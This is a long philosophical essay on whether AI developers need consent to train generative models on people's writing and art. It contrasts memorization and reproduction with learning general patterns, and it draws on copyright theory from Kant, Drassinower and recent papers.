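# Does the Difference Between Reproducing and Learning from Data Matter Morally for Consent?

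## What a model takes from data, what it gives back, and what consent does

Generative AI models are programs that produce text, images, music or code. Developers train them by running an enormous collection of existing material through a program and adjusting the program until its output resembles that material. People made the material, and some of it describes other people. Developers took most of it from the open web, usually without asking anyone.

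One defence of this practice is that people may well be owed something when a system replays pieces of their work, but each is owed much less, and perhaps nothing, when it only picks up general patterns from millions of works. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, argued along these lines in a January 2024 court filing, in a lawsuit the music company Concord had brought against it. The filing described a model that stores numerical parameters, "not the texts of the training data". Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024), a computer scientist and a lawyer, quote the filing at length in *The Files Are in the Computer* and think it misleading. Much of what follows about the inside of a model draws on their essay.

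Consent can be examined through three hypothetical people whose writing was used to train a model without anyone asking them. A famous novelist wrote a book that the model can recite, page after page, once someone types in an opening line. An obscure novelist wrote a book that was in the same training data, but nobody has got the model to produce even a paragraph of it. A private person never published a book, but a web crawler collected years of their posts on a public forum, some about an illness and some about work. If the defence is right, the obscure novelist has a much weaker complaint than the famous one, although the developer treated both books the same way.

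### Three acts under one name

The word "training" runs together at least three acts, and the defence fits only one of them at all well.

A developer begins by copying whole works, including those of all three people. It downloads pages or scans books, cleans up the text, cuts it into pieces and stores it, often keeping the collection for the next model. Even if the finished model held no passage of either novel, the developer would still have made a dataset containing both in full.

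The developer then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its outputs. The model acquires general patterns at this stage, along with any passages it memorizes. When people say that a model "only learns", they mean this step.

After training, the developer can still limit what users receive by refusing certain requests or by checking each output against a list of protected works before the user sees it. Such a filter changes the outputs but not what the model contains. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare this to Google Books, which holds complete scans of its books but shows searchers only snippets and permanently withholds some pages.

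A developer could collect a dataset and never train on it, or train on it and then delete it. A system can also reproduce a text that training never stored in its model's weights. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system looks up documents when a user asks a question and adds them to the model's input, and the model builds its answer from them. A chatbot that does this could quote the obscure novelist word for word even though the underlying model cannot recite a line of her book. The claim that the model only learned from her book may therefore be true but irrelevant to whether the product reproduces it.

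People can also want different things at each point. In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues at Sony AI (2026) distinguish consent to the use of a work in building a model, consent to its influence on outputs, and consent to how people then distribute those outputs. A musician might let a company use her songs to build a model but refuse to have songs in her style on a streaming service. They argue that a single yes or no at the training stage settles all future uses of the model at once, so she has no say over how, where or for how long anyone uses it.

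### How predicting the next word yields patterns and passages

Text models learn by predicting the next word. Desai and Riedl (2024), in *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, explain the method by starting from its simplest form, a table. If English had 50,000 words, one could count how often each word follows each other word in a large body of text, and fill in a table of 50,000 by 50,000 probabilities. Because this table uses only the previous word, it gives the same predictions after "the deep blue" and "a sweet blue". A table that uses the previous two words can make "sea" more likely after the first phrase and "berry" more likely after the second, but it needs 125 trillion entries. Longer contexts make tables impractically large, so a neural network instead approximates the probabilities with a much smaller set of weights.

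Training the network goes step by step. The weights start at random values. The network reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word or word-fragment (a "token") that could come next. The training program compares this guess with the token that really came next and computes a score for how surprising the right answer was. It then nudges the weights so that the same answer would surprise the network a little less, and moves on. Over a document of *n* tokens the score is

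L(θ) = −log ∏ f_θ(x_i | x_1, …, x_{i−1}), with the product running from i = 1 to n,

where θ stands for the weights and f_θ for the probability that the network gives to the true token x_i after everything before it. With natural logarithms, a token to which the network gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the score. One at 0.5 adds about 0.7, and one at 0.99 adds almost nothing.

The network can bring this number down by generalizing or by memorizing. It can learn that verbs tend to follow subjects, or that people who mention something dirty often go on to mention washing it, which helps with sentences it has never seen. But no general rule gives the birthplace of Alexander Hamilton, to take Desai and Riedl's example, or the university that employs a particular professor. To predict such facts well, the network has to store them. The score does not distinguish between the two methods.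 Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) point out in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* that the perfect solution to the training task is to memorize which token follows every opening stretch of text in the data. Models fall far short of that, and much of what they can do comes from generalizing. Still, memorizing directly serves the training objective, so a developer who wants less of it has to take steps against it. Desai and Riedl suggest leaving out, for example, every fifth page of a novel, so that the model learns the language without being able to reproduce large stretches of the book.

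It helps to fix some terms. *Reproducing* means giving back a particular item of training data, exactly or nearly so. *Learning*, or generalizing, means acquiring patterns from many items that let a model produce things that were in none of them. *Memorization* is a state of the model: it has memorized an item if someone could reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of that item from it, by any means whatever. *Extraction* is deliberately getting a model to output a memorized item, and *regurgitation* is the model's doing so when the user did not seek it. (Cooper and Grimmelmann use "regurgitation" for both cases, but the narrower sense keeps accident and intention apart.)

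These definitions are stricter than everyday speech. A model that gives Hamilton's birthplace has stored a fact that thousands of pages may have contained, and none of those pages can be rebuilt from it. On Carlini and colleagues' definition, the fewer training documents contain a string, the stronger the case of memorization when the model produces it, so the spelling of a common word hardly counts and one person's telephone number does. Resemblance to training data is not enough to show memorization either. Cooper and Grimmelmann compare two images. An image model given only the name Ann Graham Lotz returned a grainy but unmistakable copy of one photograph of her from its training set. Another system, asked for Darth Vader in a bicycle accident in the English town of Telford, drew a recognizable Vader in a scene that no photograph or film had ever shown. The Vader picture is learning in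 the sense above, but the film company might still object to it.

### Neither an archive nor free of stored text

Two common descriptions of a trained model are misleading. One is that the model is an archive that looks up works and pastes them together. The other is that it contains only statistics, so if it outputs a newspaper article, the user must have put the article in the prompt.

A model stores information differently from an archive. A photograph on a disk has its own location, which an index records. Whatever a model retains of a given novel is spread over many weights, each of which also contributes to many other abilities. The model has no index, and nobody can list everything a large model has memorized or identify the weights that hold a particular chapter.

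The economist Tyler Cowen argued for the opposite view after *The New York Times* sued OpenAI in December 2023 over articles that ChatGPT had continued almost word for word. He wrote that if you measure a toothpick precisely enough and choose a suitable code, you can read that day's paper off it, and he asked why the toothpick company shouldn't be sued too. Cooper and Grimmelmann reply that in the toothpick case all the information comes from the person measuring, while in the newspaper's examples the prompt held the opening of an article and the model supplied hundreds of words that were not in the prompt. They also asked ChatGPT to repeat the opening lines of a *Star Trek* series, and then a parody about a diner that they had just made up, and it repeated both equally well. Repeating the prompt is therefore no evidence of memorization, but a long continuation that matches one existing text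 and no other is very hard to explain in any other way.

The defence also relies on the word "patterns". A model does store patterns, but a pattern can be as loose as the usual shape of a cat or as tight as the fact that one particular word follows another in the first sentence of a particular novel. A model that stores enough tight patterns from a novel stores the novel. The writer Ted Chiang described ChatGPT as a blurry JPEG of the web, an image file that has lost detail in compression. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that some parts of the picture are blurred and others nearly sharp. Researchers have measured how much is sharp, and it varies between models. Whether a sharp part legally counts as a copy is for courts to decide, and they have not all agreed.

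To say that a model "cannot recite" the obscure novelist's book means only that nobody has yet made it do so. No known method can guarantee that a model has not memorized something in its training data, and OpenAI gave its assurances about ChatGPT before researchers found a way to extract a good deal of memorized text from it. If what a developer owes the novelist depends on memorization, neither she nor the developer can be quite sure what it owes.

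### Consent and the claim behind it

In moral philosophy, consent is an act by which a person waives a claim. A claim, often called a right, is a moral entitlement that others act, or refrain from acting, in a certain way towards its holder. For example, a patient has a claim that nobody put a needle in her arm. When she agrees to a blood test, she waives that claim against one clinician for one purpose, so the needle no longer wrongs her. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, define valid consent as consent that successfully waives a right, and stress that the waiver is usually narrow. The patient's consent to the blood test doesn't permit the clinician to hug her or anyone else to draw her blood.

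The usual conditions for valid consent in medicine, as Eyal (2025) sets them out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, are that the person has adequate information, chooses freely and is competent to make the decision. Writers disagree about how much information is adequate. Many writers on medical ethics want patients to understand the main risks and alternatives. Millum and Bromwich require only that a person understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. She need not foresee everything that will follow. For example, people can validly volunteer for a trial of an experimental vaccine even though nobody knows all its effects and the trial is run to find them out.

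The private person's consent may fail even the undemanding standard. Suppose the forum's terms of service allow it to pass posts to AI developers. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a survey paper on public and professional attitudes to AI, notes that platforms may claim their users' consent to AI uses when ordinary users are not fully aware of what they agreed to. Someone who clicked "accept" to ask about a medication, with no idea that the terms covered AI, did not know what she was consenting to.

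Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, go further and doubt that informed consent to generative AI is possible. A voice actor who licenses recordings for audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence that a synthetic version of the voice may speak, including hate speech and political endorsements. The actor also cannot really withdraw, because removing one person's influence from the weights is very hard without retraining the model. The worry about withdrawal seems to me to hold under any theory of consent.

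The worry about foresight is weaker. If the actor's claim concerns only the making of the model, the actor needs to understand only that in order to consent, as with the vaccine. If the actor has a separate claim over what others make them appear to say, and a fake endorsement touches it, then agreeing to audiobooks did not waive that claim and the developer needs further consent.

All of this assumes that there is a claim to waive. O'Neil (2018) argues in *Consent in Clinical Research* that if a study would not wrong its subjects even without their consent, they have no right that needs waiving, so researchers need not ask. In one of his examples, researchers routinely look for patterns across thousands of medical records without asking the patients, and few people object so long as the records stay confidential. In another, many believe that storing leftover tissue for research does require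 consent, although nobody touches the patient again. Training on the private person's posts resembles the records study if one considers the patterns, and the tissue bank if one considers the stored collection.

A lack of harm does not settle the matter either. O'Neil recalls an experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital, where researchers injected patients with live cancer cells without telling them what the injection contained. The researchers argued that it carried no serious risk, but they still infringed the patients' right to decide what happened to their bodies. So the obscure novelist may have a claim even if the model never costs her a sale. The dispute is over whether she has any claim against a model learning from her book, and that question comes before whether she consented.

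Developers sometimes argue instead that asking everyone is impossible. In doing so, they concede that people may have a claim but hold that something outweighs it. O'Neil allows that weak rights can give way to important research, but he separates two reasons for not asking: that asking would be too burdensome, and that too many people would refuse. He finds the second highly questionable because it uses people's refusals as grounds for overriding them. A developer who says it could not write to every author on the web is giving the first reason. One who says a model built only from willing authors' work would be too weak is closer to giving the second.

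### Permission and other debts

The claim that a developer "owes less" to people whose work it merely learned from could be about permission, payment, credit or protection from harm. A developer could have one of these obligations without having the others.

Paying authors without their permission is a familiar arrangement. Desai and Riedl propose a small fee on book sales, which a collecting body would distribute to authors, on condition that the law let developers train on collections of books, even pirated ones. Both novelists would get money under that scheme, but neither could refuse. An author can also give permission without payment, by giving her work away. Crediting authors may be impossible even for a willing developer because, as Hutiri and colleagues note, it is hard to trace an output to particular works in the training data.

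Of the things a developer owes a private person, protection from harm matters most. Carlini and colleagues got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to print one individual's name, postal address, email address, telephone number and fax number. The person had put these details online as contact information for a software project, but the model gave them out outside that context. One can hold that nobody needs permission to learn English from that web page and that the developer should still have kept the model from printing the telephone number. Some duties may remain even after valid consent. O'Neil mentions the view that no consent, however well informed, releases researchers from the duty to deal with people on fair terms or the duty not to expose them to serious risk for a trivial reason.

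## The argument that learning from a work needs no permission

Nobody needs a novelist's permission to learn from her novels. A student can read a shelf of crime fiction, notice how the plots work, and then write and sell a crime novel of his own. He may have to pay for the books, but he doesn't owe the authors anything for what he learned. Many people who defend training AI on other people's work think the developer is in the student's position. If they are right, the obscure novelist never had a claim against training, and the developer didn't need her consent.

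The comparison is common in the industry. In *Training Generative AI*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, the AI researcher Andrew Ng describes aspiring artists copying masterpieces on the floor of the Getty Museum, and asks whether an AI system may fairly learn from paintings in a similar way. The music company Udio wrote on its blog that its model had "listened" to recordings much as students do. Boyd (2024), in *When Is Fair Use "Fair" for AI (and When Is It "Use")?*, quotes Udio and sets the reasoning out premise by premise. In a shorter form, with an exception for copying added, this parity argument runs:

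1. People may learn from any work that they may lawfully read, watch or hear, and may use what they learn to make and sell new works, without asking anyone.
2. A model that a developer trains on such a work does what is relevantly the same.
3. So the training wrongs no one, unless the model copies the work.

Much depends on the word "relevantly". A model takes in far more than any person could, and far faster. Boyd's longer version of the argument includes the premise that neither amount nor speed matters morally. Ng is sympathetic to the comparison but lists both among the differences that bear on fairness. Anyone who makes the argument must also explain why copying a work wrongs its author when learning from it doesn't.

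### An artist's three complaints

The philosopher E. Shoemaker defended a version of the argument in a 2024 article in *Philosophy and Technology*. Artists often say that AI art is theft, and *AI Art is Theft* (Goetze 2024) defends that charge. Shoemaker takes the artists to mean that copyright law should forbid using their work for AI art without permission, whether or not it does now.

The test case is an invented digital artist, David Davidson, who makes a modest living from commissions. His fans begin posting pictures that the image generator Midjourney made in his style. One shows a Valkyrie riding a griffon and looks a lot like a picture he has published. Another shows Sherlock Holmes playing chess with Watson, a scene he has already spent hours on for a customer. Davidson then learns that Midjourney's developer used everything he had posted until about a year earlier.

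He can complain of displacement, since people who would have paid him can now get a passable substitute at once and almost free. Shoemaker takes this complaint seriously but denies that it has anything to do with copyright. Power looms ruined weavers, and nobody thinks copyright should have protected them. It would be odd if workers who happen to produce copyrightable things deserved more protection from new machines than other workers.

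Davidson can also complain of free-riding, since Midjourney could not have picked up his style without his pictures and now stands to collect money that he expected to earn. Shoemaker answers by comparing copyrights with patents. In the United States, anyone who writes down or draws something original gets a copyright without applying. A patent applicant has to show that an invention is new, useful and not obvious, and only 55.8% of the applications filed between 1996 and 2005 ended in a patent. In return, the patent holder may stop other people from using the invention at all, whereas a copyright holder can mainly stop them from copying. If artists could forbid every valuable use of their pictures, they would have the power of a patent without meeting its requirements. They would also all need licences from whoever influenced them, since artists learn from each other's pictures all the time.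 Shoemaker expects that struggling artists would pay the big sellers of art and media far more in fees than they collected.

Shoemaker says a narrower legal right, against AI training alone, would be ad hoc, because free-riding gives no reason to forbid machines from doing what human artists do to one another every day. The public also has an interest in cheap pictures, and Shoemaker thinks consumers would gain more than artists would lose.

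The remaining complaint is that Davidson has lost control of his style. He used to decide, in effect, which pictures in his manner existed, and now fans use Midjourney to make posters for political causes he detests. Shoemaker distinguishes mimicking an artist's style from impersonating the artist. A poster that passes for Davidson's own work may well wrong him, but so would a forgery made by a human. If honest imitation also wronged him, then every painter who picked up something of his manner would have wronged him too.

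This argument relies on a comparison between an image generator and a journal. In Shoemaker's example, a visitor to the Louvre records in great detail the range of the sculptures' heights, their materials, motifs and curves, the shadows they cast, and how these properties go together. She sells the journal to a friend who wants to become a sculptor. No page of it is a copy of any sculpture. Shoemaker thinks an image generator likewise contains a record of the properties of its training pictures, and not copies of them.

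The patent reply works well against a right over every use of a work, but not against a right that covers only training. Shoemaker mainly objects that this narrower right is arbitrary, which is true only if human learning and machine training are alike in the respects that matter. The argument assumes that likeness more than it proves it. Shoemaker also concedes one morally relevant difference. Human artists add to the stock of art they draw on, and each can take only so many commissions, while image generators resemble an invasive plant that crowds out the others in the same soil. Shoemaker recommends public money for the arts in response. Other writers think a difference of this kind justifies restricting training, even if a model learns just as people do.

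### Why copying a book wrongs its author

Immanuel Kant offered an explanation in *On the wrongfulness of unauthorized publication of books*, which a Berlin monthly printed in May 1785. Printers were reissuing popular authors' books without a licence, and Kant was one of the victims, according to the archive Primary Sources on Copyright. But he did not accuse the printers of stealing property, because he held that whoever buys a book owns that copy and may burn it in front of the author.

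Kant's argument in *Of The Injustice of Counterfeiting Books* (English translation, 1798) starts from the idea that a book is a speech. The author addresses the public, and the publisher only delivers the speech in the author's name. Anyone who conducts another person's business in that person's name and against his will must give up the profits and compensate for the losses. An unauthorized printer does this, so he owes the author or, more often, the publisher whom the author chose. Buying a copy gives the printer rights over that copy, but it cannot give him a right to make another person answer for words spoken in public.

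Kant's account allows you to shorten, enlarge or rework someone's book until it is substantially a new one and publish it under your own name, because you are then the one speaking. You may also translate it, since a translation is a different speech even when the thoughts are the same. You may copy a drawing or a cast that you have lawfully bought and sell the copies, because Kant thought that an artwork, unlike a book, exists as a thing on its own and not only as somebody's act.

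On Kant's view, then, a model that learned from the obscure novelist's book and writes other stories does not make her speak. A model that recites the famous novelist's book to a user comes close to doing what the unauthorized printer did. This is a reason to draw the line between learning and reproducing, and Shoemaker relies on it in arguing that training can't take over Davidson's power to decide how he addresses the public, because no audience sees his pictures during training. But Kant expressly excluded pictures from his theory, so protecting them requires extending it. Kant would have given Davidson no complaint even if Midjourney had returned an exact copy of his Valkyrie.

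Abraham Drassinower, a Canadian law professor, gives the idea a modern form in *What's Wrong with Copying?* (2015). He argues from existing law that copyright protects acts of speaking, and he rejects the usual view that it exists to protect valuable things. IP Osgoode (2016), a Canadian legal blog, reported two of his examples from a talk. A telephone directory may be worth more than a romantic poem, but only the poem gets copyright. And if two people independently write the same poem, both are authors and neither infringes the other's right. If the poem were the first writer's property, the second would have taken it. In Drassinower's view, an infringer compels another person's speech by deciding what is done with it without her authority. He concludes in *Copyright Infringement as Compelled Speech* that an author's rights cover only uses of the work that communicate, and that they must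 leave other people free to answer her, even when answering means reproducing some of what she wrote.

On Drassinower's account, some copying isn't a "use" of the work at all. Borghi, in *Copyright use and the many faces of property*, describes two American cases that Drassinower discusses. One company repeatedly copied students' essays to detect plagiarism, and Google scanned books to make them searchable. The courts excused both under fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. Drassinower thinks neither company needed an excuse, because neither treated the texts as something said to somebody. Mizrahi's (2024) doctoral thesis, *Following Generative AI Down the Rabbit Hole*, builds on Drassinower and likewise argues that copyright doesn't cover the copying in AI development.

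Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, argues that learning from a work needs no permission, even if a developer must copy a whole book to train a model. A novel about the Napoleonic wars can teach a reader some history and also how to write novels, and copyright has never let an author charge for either lesson. Unlike a reader, a computer has to make a digital copy first, but no one ever reads that copy. Bracha compares it to a poem that a lander prints out on the dark side of the Moon, where nobody will see it. The exemption ends where the system's output repeats a work or comes very close to it, since a person then receives the author's expression.

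Carys Craig, another Canadian law professor, made the sharpest objection to Drassinower at the talk. She argued that repeating someone's words doesn't make that person speak. If the copier omits the original speaker's name, the public has no reason to connect the words with her, and she has, if anything, been silenced. If the copier includes her name, that acknowledges her as the author. Craig's point fits chatbots well, because a model that continues a news article without a byline doesn't present the words as the newspaper's. But her point does little to weaken the distinction between learning and reproducing, because whether the wrong is compelling an author to speak or silencing her, someone has to pass her words on to an audience.

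A more troubling gap is that an account of what is wrong with copying may not cover every way an author can be wronged. Borghi discusses *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1990 decision of the California Supreme Court. Medical staff at the university had treated Moore for a rare leukaemia, and samples from his body became the source of a cell line that was patented and sold. The court refused him any ownership of the cells or the products, but let him sue for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty of loyalty a doctor owes a patient. A novelist has no such relationship with a developer she has never heard of. But the private person might have one with the forum that passed on her posts about her illness, and neither Kant nor Drassinower set out to deal with that situation.

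### If the model does hold some copies

Shoemaker's journal analogy depends on the claim that image generators contain no copies. Part of the support for this claim comes from the legal scholar Michael Murray, who points out that no part of such a system looks like a training picture. That test is too weak, because a compressed file doesn't look like the photograph inside it either, yet the right program can recover the photograph. What matters is whether anyone can get the work out. American law defines a copy as an object from which a work can be perceived "either directly or with the aid of a machine", as Brauneis (2024) notes in *Copyright and the Training of Human Authors and Generative Machines*.

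Sometimes they can. Brauneis cites a 2023 experiment in which researchers obtained 94 near-identical copies of training images from 175 million targeted attempts, and text models recite passages too. Shoemaker does allow that a suitable prompt may produce a look-alike, but treats this as unusual and leaves the journal analogy as it was. It needs changing. Suppose the visitor's journal has general notes on nearly every sculpture in the museum, and for a few of them also has measurements so exact that a mason could carve a duplicate. She can no longer say that her journal copies nothing. She can still say it about most of the sculptures, and a defender of training can repair the argument in the same way:

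1. People may learn from any work that they may lawfully read, but may not pass the work itself on to others without its author's permission.
2. A model that has acquired only patterns from a work does what a learner does, and a model that replays the work to its users does what an unauthorized publisher does.
3. So people whose work a model replays have a claim against its developer, and people whose work it only learned from have none.

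This version is better than the original because it doesn't rely on a false statement about what models contain, and because Kant and Drassinower give a reason for putting the line where this version draws it. Its verdicts are definite. The famous novelist has a claim, the obscure novelist has none, and the private person has one only if the model repeats her posts to somebody.

The repair leaves open whether the wrong lies in storing a passage or in replaying it. If the wrong lies in addressing an audience, a passage that is stored in the weights but never output wrongs nobody. Brauneis mentions a similar legal position, that a memorized work should perhaps not count as a copy if it is very unlikely to be output or if a filter reliably blocks it. A developer could then satisfy the famous novelist by blocking her book in the output, without asking her or altering the model. That seems acceptable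 while users can reach the model only through the developer's service. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter, so the developer has in effect handed over the passage as well.

Timing is a more serious difficulty for an argument about consent. A person has to consent before the act that would otherwise wrong her. When training starts, nobody knows which works the finished model will be able to recite, so a developer that accepts the repaired argument doesn't know whose permission it needs. It could ask everyone, but then the argument hasn't spared it any work. Or it could ask no one, and pay or apologize when the model recites somebody's book. The famous novelist would then have a right to compensation and to a working filter, but she would never have had the chance to refuse.

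A defender might reply that the claim concerns risk. A driver owes care to every pedestrian on the street, but owes compensation only to those he hits. Similarly, a developer might owe everyone in the training data reasonable precautions against reproducing their work, such as removing duplicates, testing the model and filtering its output, and owe something more to those whose work the model reproduces anyway. I find this the most plausible form of the repaired argument, but it no longer supports the conclusion that the obscure novelist is owed nothing, because the developer would owe her the precautions even before anyone knew whether the model could reproduce her book.

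### Whether a company inherits a reader's freedom

Both versions of the argument take a freedom that people have and extend it to a company with a machine. Boyd objects that only human beings, or at least beings with moral status, listen, study and learn, so applying those words to a program hides a jump in the reasoning. He is right about the words, but a defender of the argument does not need them. The engineers are people, and they use a computer to find patterns in books, as a linguist might use one to count verbs. The question is whether the freedom to learn covers learning by that method, on that scale, for that purpose.

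Brauneis doubts this argument. He points out that authors usually pay for the works they learn from, directly by buying books, for instance, or indirectly by sitting through advertisements. No general rule lets a student photocopy a novel just to learn from it. The Consumer Technology Association, an American trade body, told the patent office that "To read is not to infringe". That is true of reading, but if it also excused every copy made so that a computer can "read", it would excuse training on pirated books, since merely reading a pirated copy doesn't infringe copyright either.

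Bracha would answer that a computer only processes its copy, whereas a student reads his. Brauneis responds with a thought experiment in which an employer gives its staff drugs that take away all pleasure in reading, then has them read copyrighted books and write essays to order. If copying needs no permission whenever nobody enjoys the expression, the employer may copy every book in existence for them. Brauneis thinks that can't be right, because authors write to teach as well as to entertain, and the price of a book covers both. The two scholars agree that no author can stop a reader from learning how novels work, but they disagree about whether she may charge for the copy that the learning requires when the learner is a machine. The parity argument can't settle this, since it has to assume one answer.

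Brauneis gives a reason why scale matters that Boyd's premises leave out. Copyright law restricts showing or performing a work much less than copying it, and Brauneis attributes this largely to the weakness of human memory. If we could all recall every page we had ever glanced at, letting someone see a book would be much the same as giving her a copy, and the law would hardly treat the two so differently. Training is not subject to that limit. By one estimate, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 10 trillion words in three months, and a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need some 76,000 years to get through them. So amount and speed can matter even if no particular number of books is too many, because human limits on both helped make it safe to let people read freely. This weakens the case for extending that freedom to companies, but it doesn't by itself establish that the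 obscure novelist has a claim, which would require saying what she was entitled to and lost.

One candidate is the audience she wrote for. OpenAI has stressed that it trains on "publicly available internet materials". Brauneis replies that people make things public to win an argument, sell concert tickets, earn money from advertisements, be liked, or tell friends and family what they are up to. All of these purposes need a human reader who can react, remember and act. The private person who described her illness on a forum was hoping for an answer, perhaps from someone with the same diagnosis. She accepted that strangers might read her posts, but it is a stretch to say that she also accepted uses that involve no reader. This doesn't prove that she had a right to be asked, but it does mean that a developer can't treat her public posting as permission.

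Borghi adds a difference in who owns the result. He does not dispute Drassinower's view that a purely technical use needs no permission, but he worries that the user, having taken freely, ends up as the exclusive owner of something she did not originate, as the holders of the patent on Moore's cells did. A student of crime fiction owns the novel he writes, but no one owns his grasp of plotting. A developer that keeps its model's weights private owns the equivalent of that grasp and can sell access to it.

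## Arguments that learning from a work still needs permission

Anyone who argues that a novelist can refuse to let a developer train on her book has to explain why she can't also refuse to let a student learn from it. In *Who Should Own the Products of Generative AI?* (2023), the philosopher Nicholas Kreuder raises this difficulty himself, with an example from his own job. A teacher writes an essay on how to write philosophy and assigns it to his students. He owns the essay, and it shapes what they write from then on, but he surely doesn't own a share of their essays. An argument against training that also gave him a claim on their work would prove too much.

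James McIntyre's *The Right to Restrict AI Training* (2026) offers two ways around the problem. Bozenhard's reply in the same journal, *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training* (2026), criticizes both and proposes another.

### A right that yields to freedom of thought

One of McIntyre's arguments begins by giving authors a great deal of power:

1. An author's right over her work resembles a patent. It covers uses that copy nothing, so anyone who wants to learn from the work needs her permission.
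2. When a person learns from the work, his freedom of thought normally outweighs her right.
3. A model has no moral status, and so no freedom of thought.
4. Her right therefore still holds against training.

This answers Shoemaker's complaint that a right against training alone would be arbitrary. The author has the same right against everyone, and the cases differ only in whether the other party has a competing right. The teacher's students don't need permission because, as thinkers, they have one. A commenter in the online discussion *Lawmakers should introduce regulations to make it an infringement* notes that, on this reasoning, the rule might have to change if we ever thought of some AIs as persons with rights.

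One objection is that the developer's engineers have freedom of thought and use the model as a linguist uses her computer. But the linguist learns something about the novels she studies, whereas training stores patterns in the model's weights without anyone at the company having to learn about an obscure novelist's plots. If the novelist refuses permission, the staff can still read her book and think what they like about it. The model's users lose something they might have learned from it, though they can read her book too.

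Freedom of thought may also protect less than the argument needs. *The Autonomous Mind* (McCarthy-Jones, 2019) divides it into rights not to reveal one's thoughts, not to be penalized for them and not to have others manipulate them. A fee for working out how crime plots are built might count as a penalty on thought, but a fee for selling a crime novel that uses the lesson is harder to treat as a violation of any of these rights. McIntyre would also need something like freedom of expression to leave the student free to sell his novel. This would be a small change to his argument, since on his view models have no right to free expression either.

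The word "outweighs" raises another problem. Philosophers often discuss a hiker who breaks into a locked cabin to survive a blizzard. His need outweighs the owner's right, so he acts permissibly, but most people think he should pay for the door. If freedom of thought outweighs the teacher's right, the students would seem to owe the teacher something too. McIntyre could reply that the teacher's right never covered human learning. The students would then owe nothing, but the argument would no longer start from a single right against everyone, and it would need another reason to think the right covers machines.

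McIntyre himself doubts that starting point, because the nature of authorship makes him sceptical that authors have such extensive rights. *IP's Pluralism Puzzle*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, finds serious objections to every attempt to justify intellectual property by a single value, whether natural right, efficiency or personality. Stephan Kinsella argues in *The Problem with Intellectual Property* (2026) that property rights exist so that people can use scarce things without fighting over them, and a novel isn't scarce in that sense because any number of people can read it at once. On the other side, the philosopher Adam Moore gives five arguments for intellectual property and answers the main objections to it in a new book, described in UW Information School's *Professor advocates for intellectual property rights in world of AI* (2026). But a good defence of ordinary copyright wouldn't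 be enough here, since McIntyre's premise requires authors to control uses that copy nothing.

### Cameras in the gallery

McIntyre prefers an argument that gives authors no power over what others learn from their work. An art gallery may ban photography and still let visitors look for as long as they like, but it has no say over what they remember or what they paint at home. McIntyre thinks a website's owner may likewise block web crawlers that collect pages for training and still admit people with ordinary browsers. The teacher's case does not count against this argument, because his students read the essay he gave them and used no device he had banned.

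Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture-capital firm that invests in AI companies, would reject the conclusion. In *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* (2026), he argues that people may read, analyse and build on whatever they can lawfully access, and that publishers should not use contracts or technical barriers to restrict access to public information. But lawful access doesn't permit every use. Visitors to a free gallery, for example, are there lawfully but are not thereby entitled to set up a tripod to photograph the works.

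The comparison is weaker at another point, because a visitor who looks at a painting copies nothing, while a browser has to download a copy of every page it displays. The blogger giovanh (2025) similarly observes in *Why training AI can't be IP theft* that nobody can mechanically separate the ability to train on material from the ability to view it. So the website's owner is banning a purpose rather than a copying device. Owners may do that as well, as when a library admits readers but turns away a wedding party, but a rule about purposes could also apply to human visitors. A crime-fiction site might forbid aspiring novelists to read it for technique. McIntyre could again appeal to freedom of thought to limit the conditions that owners may impose on people, and this time his argument wouldn't depend on authors having anything like a patent.

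Bozenhard objects that McIntyre's argument, which is meant to show that creators may restrict how others capture their work, instead gives that power to whoever owns the site. McIntyre answers that "creators are sometimes able to exercise significant leverage over proprietors" and may negotiate protection. Bozenhard replies that few of them can. Most artists depend on galleries for their audience, buyers and reputation, and people who publish online depend on the big platforms in much the same way. Some owners also train on the material themselves. Meta uses public Facebook and Instagram posts going back to 2007, and in many countries users have no practical way to opt out, so artists there must accept training or give up the audience they reach on those platforms.

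This seems right, and the three people's cases show how much it matters. The famous novelist might get a promise from the sites that carry her work. The private person can't bargain with her forum, and if the forum sells her posts to a developer, the gallery argument gives her no grounds to complain. The argument may not cover the obscure novelist at all, because a developer that buys a used copy of her book and scans the pages hasn't visited anyone's website, and buying a book doesn't make the buyer a guest on someone else's premises.

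This means that McIntyre's argument can't by itself give authors a right to refuse, but it doesn't refute what he says about website owners. Hutiri and colleagues report that many owners already use the power he describes by restricting crawlers or rewriting their terms of service.

### Answering for what one borrows

McIntyre defines learning as extracting patterns from information, which people and models both do, and thinks "it's not remotely clear what the qualitative difference would amount to". Bozenhard goes along with the definition but replies that people, unlike models, are responsible for what they learn and for what they make of it. He calls this "inspirational responsibility".

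Responsibility for how we use other people's work is partly moral, since a plagiarist deserves blame for taking credit that belongs to someone else. It is also partly aesthetic. James Joyce deserves praise for what *Ulysses* does with the *Odyssey*, and some writers of fan fiction may deserve blame for adding nothing interesting to the original. Bozenhard thinks we are responsible even for learning that doesn't lead to any work, since we might ask a man to explain why he is reading a book of misogynistic jokes. On the usual view, an AI system can't deserve praise or blame and has no reasons to give. Bozenhard argues that creative work depends on this kind of responsibility, because it sustains attribution, originality and trust among colleagues, and that this gives us grounds to restrict training while leaving human learning alone.

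One reply is that developers can answer. Bozenhard anticipates this, saying in a parenthesis that responsibility may then be so widely distributed that there is too much of it. But hundreds of people work on a film, and the studio still has to answer for it if the script turns out to be stolen. Similarly, somebody at the developer decided to collect the novels, and the novelist can ask that person why.

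Joyce could say why he took the *Odyssey* and what he was doing with it in each episode of *Ulysses*. An executive at an AI company can explain why the company collected novels, but can't say whether, or how much, a particular output draws on an obscure novelist's work, because tracing outputs to single works is so hard. Developers can answer for the policy, but nobody can answer for the individual borrowing, which is what artists usually hold each other to account for. A user who publishes the output is responsible for publishing it, but knows even less about where it came from.

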